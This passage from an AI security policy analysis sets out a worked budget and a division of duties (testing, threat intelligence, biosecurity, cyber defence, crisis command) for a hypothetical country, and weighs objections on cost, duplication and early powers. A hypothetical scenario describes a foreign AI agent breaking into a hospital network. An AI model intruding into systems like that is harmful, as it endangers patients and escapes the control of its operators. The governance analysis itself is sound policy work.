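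These answers support the case for a well-funded public testing body and a faster chain of command, but they don't establish who should run either. The 42 people who answered the cyber section disagreed about the form regulation should take, though 93% wanted some regulatory standard. Of the 42, 36% preferred a mixture of federal and sector rules, 31% separate rules for each sector, and 26% compulsory federal rules for all sectors.

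### An illustrative allocation for a middle-sized country

A worked example shows what a full assignment of duties and money could look like in an imaginary country with 35 million people, an economy half the size of Britain's, and no leading AI developer. The sums are rough because governments publish few budgets for this work outside testing.

Testing gets half of the AI Security Institute's £60 million a year under its 2025 plan. For biosecurity, cyber defence and crisis command, the example takes the British programmes of October 2026, spreads each over an assumed four years, halves it, and converts at $1.33 to the pound. For biosecurity, this gives:

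£165 million ÷ 4 ÷ 2 × 1.33 = about $27 million a year.

No comparable budget exists for intelligence on AI threats, so the example uses 20 analysts at the CNAS cost of $342,000 each.

| Duty | Lead body | Legal basis | Sum per year | Basis for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | AI safety institute | New statute with a right to test models sold in the country | $40m | Half of Britain's institute |
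| Threat intelligence | Domestic intelligence service | Existing intelligence law and a written ministerial direction | $7m | 20 analysts |
| Biosecurity | Public health agency | Public health law, with a duty to plan for AI-assisted outbreaks | $27m | Half of Britain's £165m initiative |
| Cyber defence | National cyber security centre | Cyber security law, with power to order urgent repairs to vital systems | $26m | Half of three British programmes worth £154m |
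| Crisis command | Unit in the prime minister's department | Emergency law allowing temporary restrictions on a model, with a quick appeal | $7m | Half of Britain's £40m agentic unit |
| Total | | | $107m | |

The total is about $3 per person. If the British programmes covered three years rather than four, the total would rise to roughly $127 million. Halving a budget is also a crude method, because a dangerous model is no easier to test in a small country and a crisis desk has to be staffed all night in a country of any size. Twenty people could keep about four seats filled around the clock, so $7 million is probably close to the minimum for the crisis unit.

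Suppose a foreign company's AI agent breaks into a hospital network. The hospital calls the cyber centre, which helps contain the intrusion and must tell the crisis unit that an AI agent may be involved. The unit contacts the developer, which has a legal duty to reply and to preserve its records. The intelligence service checks whether a foreign state is directing the agent, while the testing institute works out whether other copies could do the same. If the developer doesn't cooperate, a minister can order it to suspend the model's service in the country.

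A law that named the crisis unit as the contact and set a 24-hour deadline would cost almost nothing, and might have prevented OpenAI's long delay in reporting the Australian Medicare intrusion. But the minister still could not switch off a model running on computers abroad. To get that done, the unit would need a contact in the developer's own government and a prior agreement on what that government would do.

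Each body would also have to answer to someone outside it. A parliamentary committee could question the institute, the health agency and the cyber centre in public, and the intelligence service in private. The crisis unit should have to report every order to parliament within days, just as the AI Kill Switch Act would require the department to report its orders to Congress.

### Cost, duplication and powers ahead of evidence

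On cost, Egan and colleagues reply that $59.2 million is less than half a percent of American private investment in AI in 2024, which they put at $109.1 billion. The share is actually about 0.05 percent. This shows that the country can afford the centre, but not that the centre would spend the money well. Charging fees to large developers, as the House draft would allow, is a better answer for taxpayers. But fees would make the regulator's income depend partly on the companies it oversees, so the law should fix them rather than leave them to negotiation.

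Duplication is a more serious problem than it was when CNAS published its design. Egan and colleagues intended the Commerce centre to complement the specialists in other agencies and share its findings with them. Since then, the National Security Agency has gained its own test of hacking skills, and the House draft would add private auditors. Some overlap is useful because a second tester may catch a mistake, but developers could reasonably complain if three bodies asked for the same access in the same week. The House draft would require the commerce secretary to prevent duplication in one testing programme, and a similar rule could apply to all federal tests. In the illustrative country, the institute would run the tests of hacking ability and the cyber centre would use the results.

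The hardest objection is that governments might take strong powers before they know which dangers are real. Egan and colleagues accept much of it. They argue that the pause in training models larger than GPT-4, which more than 1,000 technology leaders and others called for in 2023, would have deprived the country of important breakthroughs. They propose preparing compulsory testing in advance and introducing it only if voluntary cooperation proves inadequate. They also argue that waiting for complete evidence would be risky, because defences take time to build and nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

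This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves "inadequate" undefined. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.1 without a British test might count, or it might be a single lapse that the company soon put right. Without a trigger agreed beforehand, each lapse would restart the argument, with the company's lawyers and the ministers who want its investment arguing for delay. A law could instead make testing compulsory for any developer that released a frontier model without offering it for review, or that failed to report a serious incident within a fixed time. Use of the power would then depend on the company's own conduct, which is much easier to establish than the probability of a catastrophe.
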